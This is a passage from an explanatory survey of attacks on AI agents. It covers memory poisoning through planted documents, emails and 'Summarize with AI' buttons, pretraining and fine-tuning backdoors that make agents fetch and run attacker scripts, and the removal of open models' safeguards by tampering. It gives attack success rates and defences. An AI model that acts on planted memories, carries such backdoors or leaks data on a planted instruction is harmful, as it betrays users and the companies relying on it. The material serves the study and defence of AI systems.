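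Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent is about to save, instead of relying on a filter for incoming text. The harness could consider where a note came from and whether the agent has authority to store it. But *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that existing checks of this kind became much less effective once attacks went beyond directly corrupting a memory. Its harder cases include memories that do harm in combination and memories that stay dormant until a particular context activates them.

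### Following a false memory from document to action

The attack's success depends as much on the model as on the harness. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and measured how often they saved a false memory, how often the harness later retrieved it, and how often the model then used it. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked about, and could not access the memory or the later conversation.

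The researchers used an automated search to write the planted text. One language model proposed a template, a second explained why it had failed on some documents, and the first revised it. This produced a single template that worked for many documents and false memories. The optimised template got GPT-5.5 to save 99.8% of false preferences and beliefs, compared with 4.2% for a simpler attack that hid the false memory in an invented user review.

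The test set paired 500 documents with false preferences, beliefs or personal facts about the user, and another 200 with false working instructions, such as always uploading exported files to a certain server. To test whether the agent would use a false memory, the researchers started a new conversation on a related subject with that memory already in the context.

| Model | False belief or preference: written | Used | False working instruction: written | Used |
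|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |

The attack rarely failed at retrieval. When a small model selected the relevant memories, it picked the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

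Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false working instruction, yet it followed 60% of those already in its memory. Across all six models, instructions to leak data were among the harder ones to plant, but agents followed them more often than any other kind once they were in memory. Models seem more likely to reject a request in a document than the same content in their own notes.

Sonnet also refused openly more often than Gemini. It did so in 42% of the cases where it saved no false belief, often explaining that the document contained a planted instruction, compared with 4% for Gemini. A model that silently ignores the attempt avoids the immediate harm, but the user doesn't learn that the document is dangerous and may give it to another agent.

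In these tests the model saved memories itself, through a tool. Other products use a separate model that reviews the conversation afterwards and saves the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave this second model only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so a false memory had to appear in the reply before it could be saved. With this setup, GPT-5.5's write rate for working instructions fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. The results also depended on the reviewing model. On the same 70 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved it 53% of the time.

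### How often does the whole attack work?

The 60–89% that the paper's abstract gives for agents' actions is only the rate of use after retrieval. An attack also has to pass the earlier stages:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

For GPT-5.5, with a working instruction and a related request, the rates from the main experiment are 91.5%, 96% and 79%, which multiply to about 69.4%.

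Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same cases through all three stages and found an overall success rate of 65.0%, from stage rates of 79.0%, 98.7% and 83.3%. This differs from the main experiment's result because that experiment measured the stages separately. To have enough false memories to study for every model, the researchers had obtained many of them by asking a model to save them. The success rate from start to finish is therefore the better guide to risk. For GPT-5.4 it was 63%, while multiplying the separately measured stage rates gives about 79%. The two figures are closer for GPT-5.5.

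Across the five models with such measurements, when the later request was related to the planted memory, attacks that planted working instructions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, and those that planted beliefs or preferences succeeded 41% to 74% of the time. When the request was unrelated, the success rate never exceeded 5%. Loading every memory into the context removed some of that protection. With GPT-5.5, the success rate of planted working instructions on unrelated requests rose from 2% to 11%, which fits the difference between Hermes and OpenClaw.

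The researchers also took some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These counts show that the results carry over to real products, but they are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked.

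### Warnings and scanners

An operator can warn the model not to save anything merely because a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a short warning and a longer one that an automated search had refined using failed attempts. They also combined the short warning with markers around the document, a version of Spotlighting. They then repeated the search for attacks, this time letting the attacker see the format of the defended prompt. The table gives the share of false beliefs and preferences that each model saved.

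| Model | No defence | Refined warning, original attack | Refined warning, adapted attack | Short warning and markers, original attack | Short warning and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
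| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The refined warning looked nearly perfect until the attacker adapted, after which Kimi saved almost two thirds of the false memories. The markers worked well for Kimi but poorly for DeepSeek, so an operator can't assume a defence tested on one model will protect another. The short warning alone barely helped the GPT models, which still saved more than 90% of the false memories.

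The refined warning fully protected Gemini and Sonnet, but a stronger attack might still get through. The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, as it did against DeepSeek with markers, so the search evidently doesn't always find the strongest attack. The warnings interfered little with normal use. With either the short or the refined warning, every model still saved something for at least 98.6% of direct requests from users.

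A scanner can inspect documents before the assistant reads them. The best one tested, based on the open model Gemma 4 26B, flagged at least 99.9% of poisoned documents and no clean ones. It could usually locate the planted passage too, which would let the harness remove only that passage. But the researchers tested it on 20 fixed templates, without an attacker who adapted to the scanner. The templates also contained instructions of some kind, so an operator can't infer from the result whether the scanner would flag a plausible false fact.

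### When the memory already contains true records

An earlier attack, MINJA, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses only conversation to target agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that include a false piece of reasoning, then gradually shortens them until a harmless-looking record remains in memory, where it can affect other users' requests. Dong and colleagues reported that more than 95% of the injections succeeded and that more than 70% of attacks achieved their aim on most datasets.

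*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that such attacks are impractical because the attacker needs access to the memory or the agent itself. The criticism is fair for a personal assistant, which a stranger can reach only through documents and messages. But in a hospital where all staff share an agent, every employee already has the access that MINJA requires.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) retested the MINJA attack on an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when a clinician asked about another. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. Those rates fell to 6.67% and 0% when the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question.

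The agent retrieved the three stored records most similar to each new question. With GPT-4o-mini, genuine records about the patient mostly displaced the false ones. Llama usually still received a false record but followed the pattern of the correct ones. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, and the attacker sent four messages instead of two, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% and 27%.

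Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital, where the memory would be far larger. Their evidence is thin, since they tested one pair of patients with two small models, and their agent measured similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into another. Searching by meaning gives less protection. Pulipaka and colleagues placed each false memory in a pool of 40 to 60, and such a search still ranked it among the top five for at least 90% of related requests. True records probably help most when they answer the same question as the false one. A stored record of the lawyers' real address might protect the office assistant, but even a large number of unrelated records would hardly help.

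Sunil and colleagues also tried having a model score how trustworthy each record was before saving it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates that reached this check, which left the memory clean but empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 records with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned.

### Cases outside the laboratory

OpenAI took months to fix the vulnerability behind SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory described earlier. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that the security researcher behind the Embrace The Red blog told OpenAI in May 2024 that websites could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June, the researcher demonstrated the whole attack, including the theft of later conversations, and OpenAI released a fix in September.

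The fix blocked the invisible images that carried the data out, but websites could still plant false memories, and those memories could still mislead the user. OpenAI had added a check against such images in December 2023, but only to the web version of ChatGPT, and the new Mac app shipped without it.

To prevent false memories from being saved, Google's Gemini generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a way around this protection. A passage planted in a document led Gemini to end its summary with a friendly question and to save false facts about the user if they gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". Gemini then treated the request to save those facts as the user's own. In MPBench, attacks that waited for a reply in this way had the highest write rate of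 any on OpenClaw.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The attack does depend on the user continuing the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice whenever it saves a memory, but the notice only helps if the user sees it and realises something is wrong. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later showed that calendar invitations, emails and shared documents could also be used to attack Gemini-powered assistants, and listed permanent memory poisoning among five types of threat.

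Those cases were demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying something similar for advertising. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts in links sent by email, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

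Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's recommendations. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now lists memory poisoning as a technique.

The buttons are a problem for any defence that separates a user's instructions from outside data. The company writes the request, but the user's click puts it in the box where users type. A harness that labels text only by where it enters the conversation would label the advertisement as the user's instruction.

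## What can keep an agent's memory trustworthy?

Agents seldom store text as they find it, so labels on incoming text are not enough to protect their memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups, and the agent saves this in its own words. When a user asks about backups weeks later, the agent retrieves what looks like its own note and sends the list to the attacker.

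The wording of such a note doesn't show where it came from, so the harness has to record its origin separately. In recent experiments, software that did this stopped almost all the attacks that used a false memory to trigger a payment or a message, but users had to answer more questions. The agent may still repeat a false memory in its answers, and repairing memory after an attack remains difficult.

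### How a memory loses its origin

Louck uses the term "laundering" for a change that hides a memory's untrusted origin but keeps its effect. It can happen in three ways:

- **The agent's own summary.** The agent paraphrases a web page, and the link to the page disappears.
- **An echo from a trusted tool.** The office assistant copies an address from an email into the company's customer database and later reads it back. The address now seems to come from the database.
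- **Manufactured agreement.** An attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies appear to confirm each other.

A filter that scores notes by how trustworthy they sound can fail against all three. Some systems instead record each memory's lineage, meaning which memories it derives from. This exposes manufactured agreement, because every copy still traces back to an untrusted source. But paraphrasing a note can make its lineage unclear, and the system must then decide whether to trust it.

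In Louck's test with three models, trusting such notes let 78% of the summary attacks succeed. Distrusting them stopped those attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear. The echo attacks succeeded 74% of the time under either policy.

Louck defines the weakness formally. Let D(x) be the trust level that a defence gives to memory x, on a scale from "untrusted" through "agent" to "trusted". If τ is any series of laundering steps, a secure defence needs

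D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

for every x and τ. Rewriting a note may lower its trust level but must not raise it.

### Authority that depends on origin

Louck's design, called TMA-NM, meets this condition by deciding what a memory may do from where it came from, and ignoring its wording:

1. **The harness fixes the label at writing.** It records the channel through which the information arrived. Text from outside may not trigger any consequential action, such as a payment, a change of settings or sending data. The user's statements and data from trusted tools may.
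2. **The label survives rewriting.** Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. A trusted tool's output likewise counts as trusted only if everything passed to the tool was trusted.
3. **The harness checks the label before acting.** It looks at the value that matters for security, such as the recipient of a message, and blocks the action if that value comes from an untrusted memory.
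4. **Only trusted parties can lift the block.** Either two independent trusted sources must supply the same value, or the user must approve the action. An approval works once, for one recipient and one amount, so an attacker can't reuse it for something else.

These labels resemble the ones CaMeL attaches to values, but they stay with a memory from one session to the next.

### From a web page to a blocked message

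Suppose a competitor publishes a web page with a false delivery address for purchase orders to one of the company's suppliers.

1. An employee asks the office assistant to collect information about the supplier. The harness fetches several pages, including the competitor's, and labels their text as untrusted.
2. The assistant saves a note that the supplier now receives orders at the new email address. The note doesn't mention the page, but the harness gives it the page's label.
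3. Three weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier an order. The harness retrieves the note, and the model requests an email to the false address.
4. The reference monitor traces the recipient to the untrusted note. The company's supplier register lists a different address, and no other trusted source supports the new one, so the monitor blocks the message.
5. The harness shows the employee the address and its source, and asks whether to use it.

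The employee would face the same question if the supplier really had changed its address. A careless "yes" would send the order to the competitor.

### What the proof covers

Louck described the design in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two trusted sources. In this model, any rule based on a note's content, or on a lineage inferred from that content, allows an attack. In one attack the program found, the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. Removing the write-time label also allows an attack. With the full design, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a consequential action based on untrusted memory without the required approval.

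A real agent has far more than three memories, so Louck also had the program check that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions.

The proof assumes that the harness labels every source correctly, that attackers can't approve actions in the user's name, and that the trusted sources are independent. The "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier would violate the first assumption. The harness also has to know which memory supplied a value. Louck concedes this is difficult when a model assembles an address from several fragments in its context.

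Requiring multiple sources can also fail if an attacker controls enough of them. In one test, an attacker controlled two trusted sources that shared an administrative domain. A monitor that only counted sources let 67% of attacks through, while one that also compared their domains stopped them all. When the attacker controlled two independent sources instead, 67% of attacks got past both monitors, and only requiring three sources stopped them.

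Louck then tested the design with eight models. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% against a lineage defence, and never against TMA-NM. Every legitimate action with two trusted sources went ahead. The comparison is less informative about other systems because Louck also built the rival defences. One was modelled on CaMeL and FIDES but treated everything in memory as clean, so it was bound to fail.

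### Labels shown and labels enforced

In November 2026, Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how often an ordinary user would have to confirm something, which Louck had not done. Six current models each worked as a back-office assistant in five simulated runs of 60 sessions, with 150 planted items in total. Motwani compared a plain memory, one with labels the model could see, and one with labels the harness also enforced. Motwani used separate runs without planted items to measure the burden on ordinary users.

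| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without the user: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
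| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four models. When a request called for an action and the memory held only untrusted information, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used it in none of 566 cases, while Llama used it in 347 of 349. When a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one, it always chose the trusted one. But a company can't know how its next model will treat a label, so Motwani still recommends enforcement.

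Every attack that succeeded on Llama under enforcement did so because the simulated user approved it. This user approved one bad request in ten. With a user who approved half of them, the success rate rose to 15%. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku declined to use the planted values, so they never sent the user a bad request to approve.

The 86% in the last column follows from how Motwani built the test. In each run, 15 legitimate facts arrived in outside documents, such as a supplier's email with a new bank account. Each fact required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it, and the harness then stored the answer as the user's own statement. That made 15 exchanges in 105 requests, or 14%, which leaves the 86%. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, not with the number of requests. Sonnet and Gemini usually asked the user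 on their own, whereas with Llama the harness had to ask for about ten confirmations per hundred requests.

The harness also lost some details because it deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, and a legitimate fact could be needed later than that. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama found every detail without a defence, but with enforcement a detail was missing for 2%, 1% and 4% of their requests, respectively.

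The way the harness merged notes made labels without enforcement even worse for the cautious models. Every five sessions, it combined entries on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date of its parts. A supplier's account number that the user had typed in could therefore become untrusted after merging with a note from a document, and the model would then ask for it again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied.

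The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted notes with untrusted ones. Keeping them separate matters for security as well as convenience, because careless merging would let an attacker lower the trust level of a true note, even though Louck's rule prevents the attacker from raising the trust level of a false one.

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, also found that agents benefit from seeing where a memory came from. One memory system stored outside statements as claims and recorded who made them. In 42 answers to questions that probed for planted text, an agent using this system never asserted a planted claim as fact. Systems that stored the same material as plain facts failed on some questions. An agent that reread the full transcript also resisted the planted claims, so keeping the source probably mattered more than the storage format. Neither Spencer nor Motwani tested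 attackers who adapted to the defence. This limitation matters most for labels that the harness doesn't enforce.

### False memories that look harmless on their own

Limits on actions don't stop a false memory from distorting an answer. To prevent that, the harness has to keep the memory out of storage or out of the context. *MemPoison* tested how well existing defences do this, using 1,227 cases at three levels:

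- **A single false record.** The attacker says that the company's production system has moved to a new address.
- **Several fragments.** The attacker mentions on one occasion that there are two systems, on another that the new one is faster, and later gives its address. The harm appears only when the agent retrieves the fragments together.
- **A dormant instruction.** A note says to copy an outside "audit" address on the monthly financial report. It has no effect until someone asks for that report.

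The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Fragments | Dormant instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Model judges each note before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41% | 20% | 54% |
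| Combined defences | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Each kind of defence addresses only part of the attack. A check before saving examines one note at a time, before the other fragments or the triggering request have arrived. If it rejected every note that might later contribute to harm, it would also reject much useful information. Ranking by source works well against fragments because the attack usually needs all of them, and a lower rank makes it less likely that they all reach the model. It hardly helps against an attack contained in a single record. Even combined, the defences let through more than one in eight dormant instructions.

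*MemPoison* used source reliability only to rank memories, not to limit what they could trigger. Origin-bound authority should do better against fragments and dormant instructions that lead to a message or payment, because it works without detecting that they are harmful. It would still depend on correctly tracing the recipient's address to the note it came from.

### Poisoning through email and calendars

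*When Agents Remember Too Much*, from July 2026, tested attacks that arrive through an assistant's tools. In one scenario, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. Across five memory systems and four models, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% later changed what the agent did. PromptArmor, a detector running on ChatGPT, caught 85% of the attacks worded as orders but only 6% of those worded politely.

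The paper proposes AM-Sentry, which has a model judge each memory before the agent saves it and again when the harness retrieves it. In the strictest version, the judge scores a new memory from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) on seven points. Three are critical: whether it could do harm, whether it touches sensitive information, and how trustworthy its source is. The other four are whether it contradicts other memories, gives instructions, can be verified and has a clear use. If C is the average of the two critical scores other than harm, and N the average of the four others, the total is

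F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

The software rejects the memory if its harm score is below 0.6 or if F is below 0.4. A second model then checks for signs that planted text has manipulated the first model.

Suppose a client's email politely announces a new address. A client's source score is 0.3, so if the judge gives 0.5 for sensitivity, C is 0.4. With scores of 0.5, 1, 0 and 1 on the remaining points, N is 0.625 and F is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. The memory passes unless the judge recognises that a changed address could do harm, so the defence depends largely on one judgement by a model.

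In the tests, that judgement was often good. With three of the models, the strictest version admitted an average of 15% of the politely worded attacks, but with the small model Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%. Adding the check at retrieval brought the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% for the three models and to about 20% for Llama. The agents became only slightly less useful. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could write messages that score well, as authors did with AI reviewers.

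### Expiry, retraction and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a planted memory stays usable, but only if the agent stores the date with the memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and in July it pays an invoice to the wrong account.

Once someone discovers an attack, the company can retract everything that came from the malicious source. Motwani tried this at the end of each run. It removed all the planted items that agents had saved in notes labelled by source, but 67% to 93% of those saved without labels remained. However, Motwani assigned sources by session, so retraction would also have removed any true fact saved in the same session as a planted document. The source records must also be safe from tampering. *From Agent Traces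 to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of such protection.

Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it, which keeps the history available for audits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether that mark has any effect by giving five systems a cancelled policy and its replacement. Graphiti returned the cancelled policy by default, and Mem0 did so with one setting changed. Both ranked it above the current policy, and agents then took the forbidden action in 43% of trials.

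Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out invalid records at retrieval reduced it to zero. Checking provenance would not have helped, because the cancelled policy was genuine. The harness therefore has to check both where a memory came from and whether it is still valid.

The agent can also try to clean up its own memory. In Chen, Xie and colleagues' tests, agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86% of poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the true memories they needed in only 56%. The result depended heavily on the harness. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory store, OpenClaw succeeded in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%.

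*memorywire* (2026) reports that the hardest memories to repair combine a true fact from a trusted source with a planted instruction. No automatic method short of wiping the memory could remove the instruction, since deleting the entry would also destroy the fact. The paper proposes setting such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) suggests gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing sound ones.

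A rollback restores a copy of the memory from before the attack. Nobody has to identify each false note, but the agent loses everything it has learned since that copy was made. The company also has to know when the attack began, which may be months before anyone notices a dormant false memory. Even after a rollback, the false content may survive in other files or return when the agent rereads the document it came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests that check whether deleted memories can be reconstructed or reappear in later sessions.

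### What each defence stops

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences by whether they act when the agent saves a memory, when the harness retrieves it, or just before it affects a decision. Expiry, retraction and rollback work on memories already in storage.

| Defence | What it stops best | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before saving | Single notes that are openly harmful | Plausible facts, fragments and dormant instructions | Rejected notes that would have been useful |
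| Check at retrieval | Cancelled records and some groups of fragments | A plausible false note that nothing contradicts | Missing information |
| Origin check before acting | Payments, messages and other actions based on untrusted notes | False answers, wrong labels and careless approvals | Questions to the user |
| Expiry | Planted notes that wait too long | Notes used before the deadline | Lost facts |
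| Retraction or rollback | Further use of a discovered falsehood | Harm already done and attacks nobody has noticed | Lost true memories |

All of these defences address outside attackers, not a model whose own goals are bad.

For the office assistant, the origin check deserves priority because it protects the actions that could do the most damage and doesn't depend on how persuasive a note is. The check doesn't apply if the assistant only answers a question about a supplier. In that case, the harness can show the source beside each remembered fact, so the employee at least sees that an address came from an unfamiliar website.

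## What happens when a component of the system is itself compromised?

Checking where a memory came from protects the office assistant only if the rest of the system is sound. An attacker may find it easier to corrupt a component than to fool the assistant from outside. The model may have learned a hidden behaviour in training, an add-on may contain a password stealer, and another agent may pass on instructions that someone planted in its mail. The harness can still limit what a corrupted model does, but it has less control over a corrupted tool, which acts after the harness has approved the call. A team of agents can also fail when none of them is corrupted.

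### Backdoors from public web pages

In pretraining, developers train a model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. They then use smaller, selected datasets to turn the model into an assistant. An attacker can poison pretraining by publishing pages that the developers' software later collects. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, a behavior that only a chosen trigger activates.

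Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. However, the backdoor was crude and only made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

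Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time, even long after the model's release.

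One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in ordinary work at the targeted company. The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
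|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

The poisoned documents behind these figures were ordinary prose, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated as fact that the command belongs with the trigger. Imitation transcripts of an agent running the command worked much less well, at 3.2% for the largest model with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a belief that nothing in later training would correct, whereas the transcripts teach a habit that later training overwrites. The prose is also harder to filter out.

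A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents in this experiment, so the result does not show that 250 web pages can take over an agent. With 2,500 documents and the rare characters as the trigger, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The rise with model size raises concern about commercial models, which are far larger, but it was observed in three small models.

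Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, but a developer can't count on it. Souly and colleagues saw one weaken slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean preference training afterwards switched such backdoors off. In the experiment with file paths, the same kind of training barely lowered the backdoor's success rate, from 92.0% to 91.3%. The poison had entered at an earlier stage in that experiment, which may explain the difference.

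### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a dataset can pass this test and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with clean data.

In their main experiment, they told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained nothing but numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. (Models can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated output in this way when both start from the same weights,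 an effect called subliminal learning.)

The likely explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name. Training could link German to either one, and it favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

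Here L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the results are:

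- no clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03
- 100,000 clean examples of the same kind: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76
- 100,000 unrelated examples, so that q = 0: about 0.03 again

The experiment showed the same pattern, since replacing the clean lists with general instruction data kept German answers at 0%.

The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, each under a system message that asked for a passing grade by any means. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that message were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, 15.7% were misaligned. Under an ordinary system message, the rate stayed near its original level.

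The language experiments used two small models, and enough poisoned data sometimes worked without clean data. But the finding undermines the common practice of approving each supplier's data separately and then combining it. Developers would also have to test the model trained on the combined data, and that test would still find nothing if it never mentioned Michael.

### Retraining a model that anyone can download

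Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone fine-tune those models, or train them further on a chosen dataset. A small dataset is often enough to remove a model's refusals. When a company gets a customised model from a contractor, somebody may have removed its refusals this way, deliberately or by accident.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tampering methods on 21 open models, searching for the best settings in each case. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. Tampering could push every model above 0.74 while the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards. One model with a defence called TAR resisted somewhat better than the undefended version, but the defence had already cut its accuracy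 on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%.

Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which the best defence withstood only several hundred steps under outside testing.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better than teaching the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. A filter flagged documents containing terms from a blocklist, and in one version a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. They showed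 no loss of unrelated abilities.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At one billion parameters, an attacker had to train the suppressed model on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone.

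That second figure is not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style, which a model learns quickly, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions about specialised facts. The twentyfold improvement is therefore good evidence that suppression adds something to filtering, but 2 million tokens is still a small obstacle. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but did not test this beyond 7 billion parameters.

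Filtering training data has a particular weakness in agents. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when the text was in its context, and an agent with a search tool can put it there. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, helped against supplied text, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both supplied text and fine-tuning.

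None of this would stop a tampered office assistant from leaking a contract, because that takes only the ability to read and send mail, which nobody can filter out of an assistant. The company can compare the model file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This would reveal a substituted file, but if the developer had unknowingly trained in a backdoor, the fingerprints would still match.

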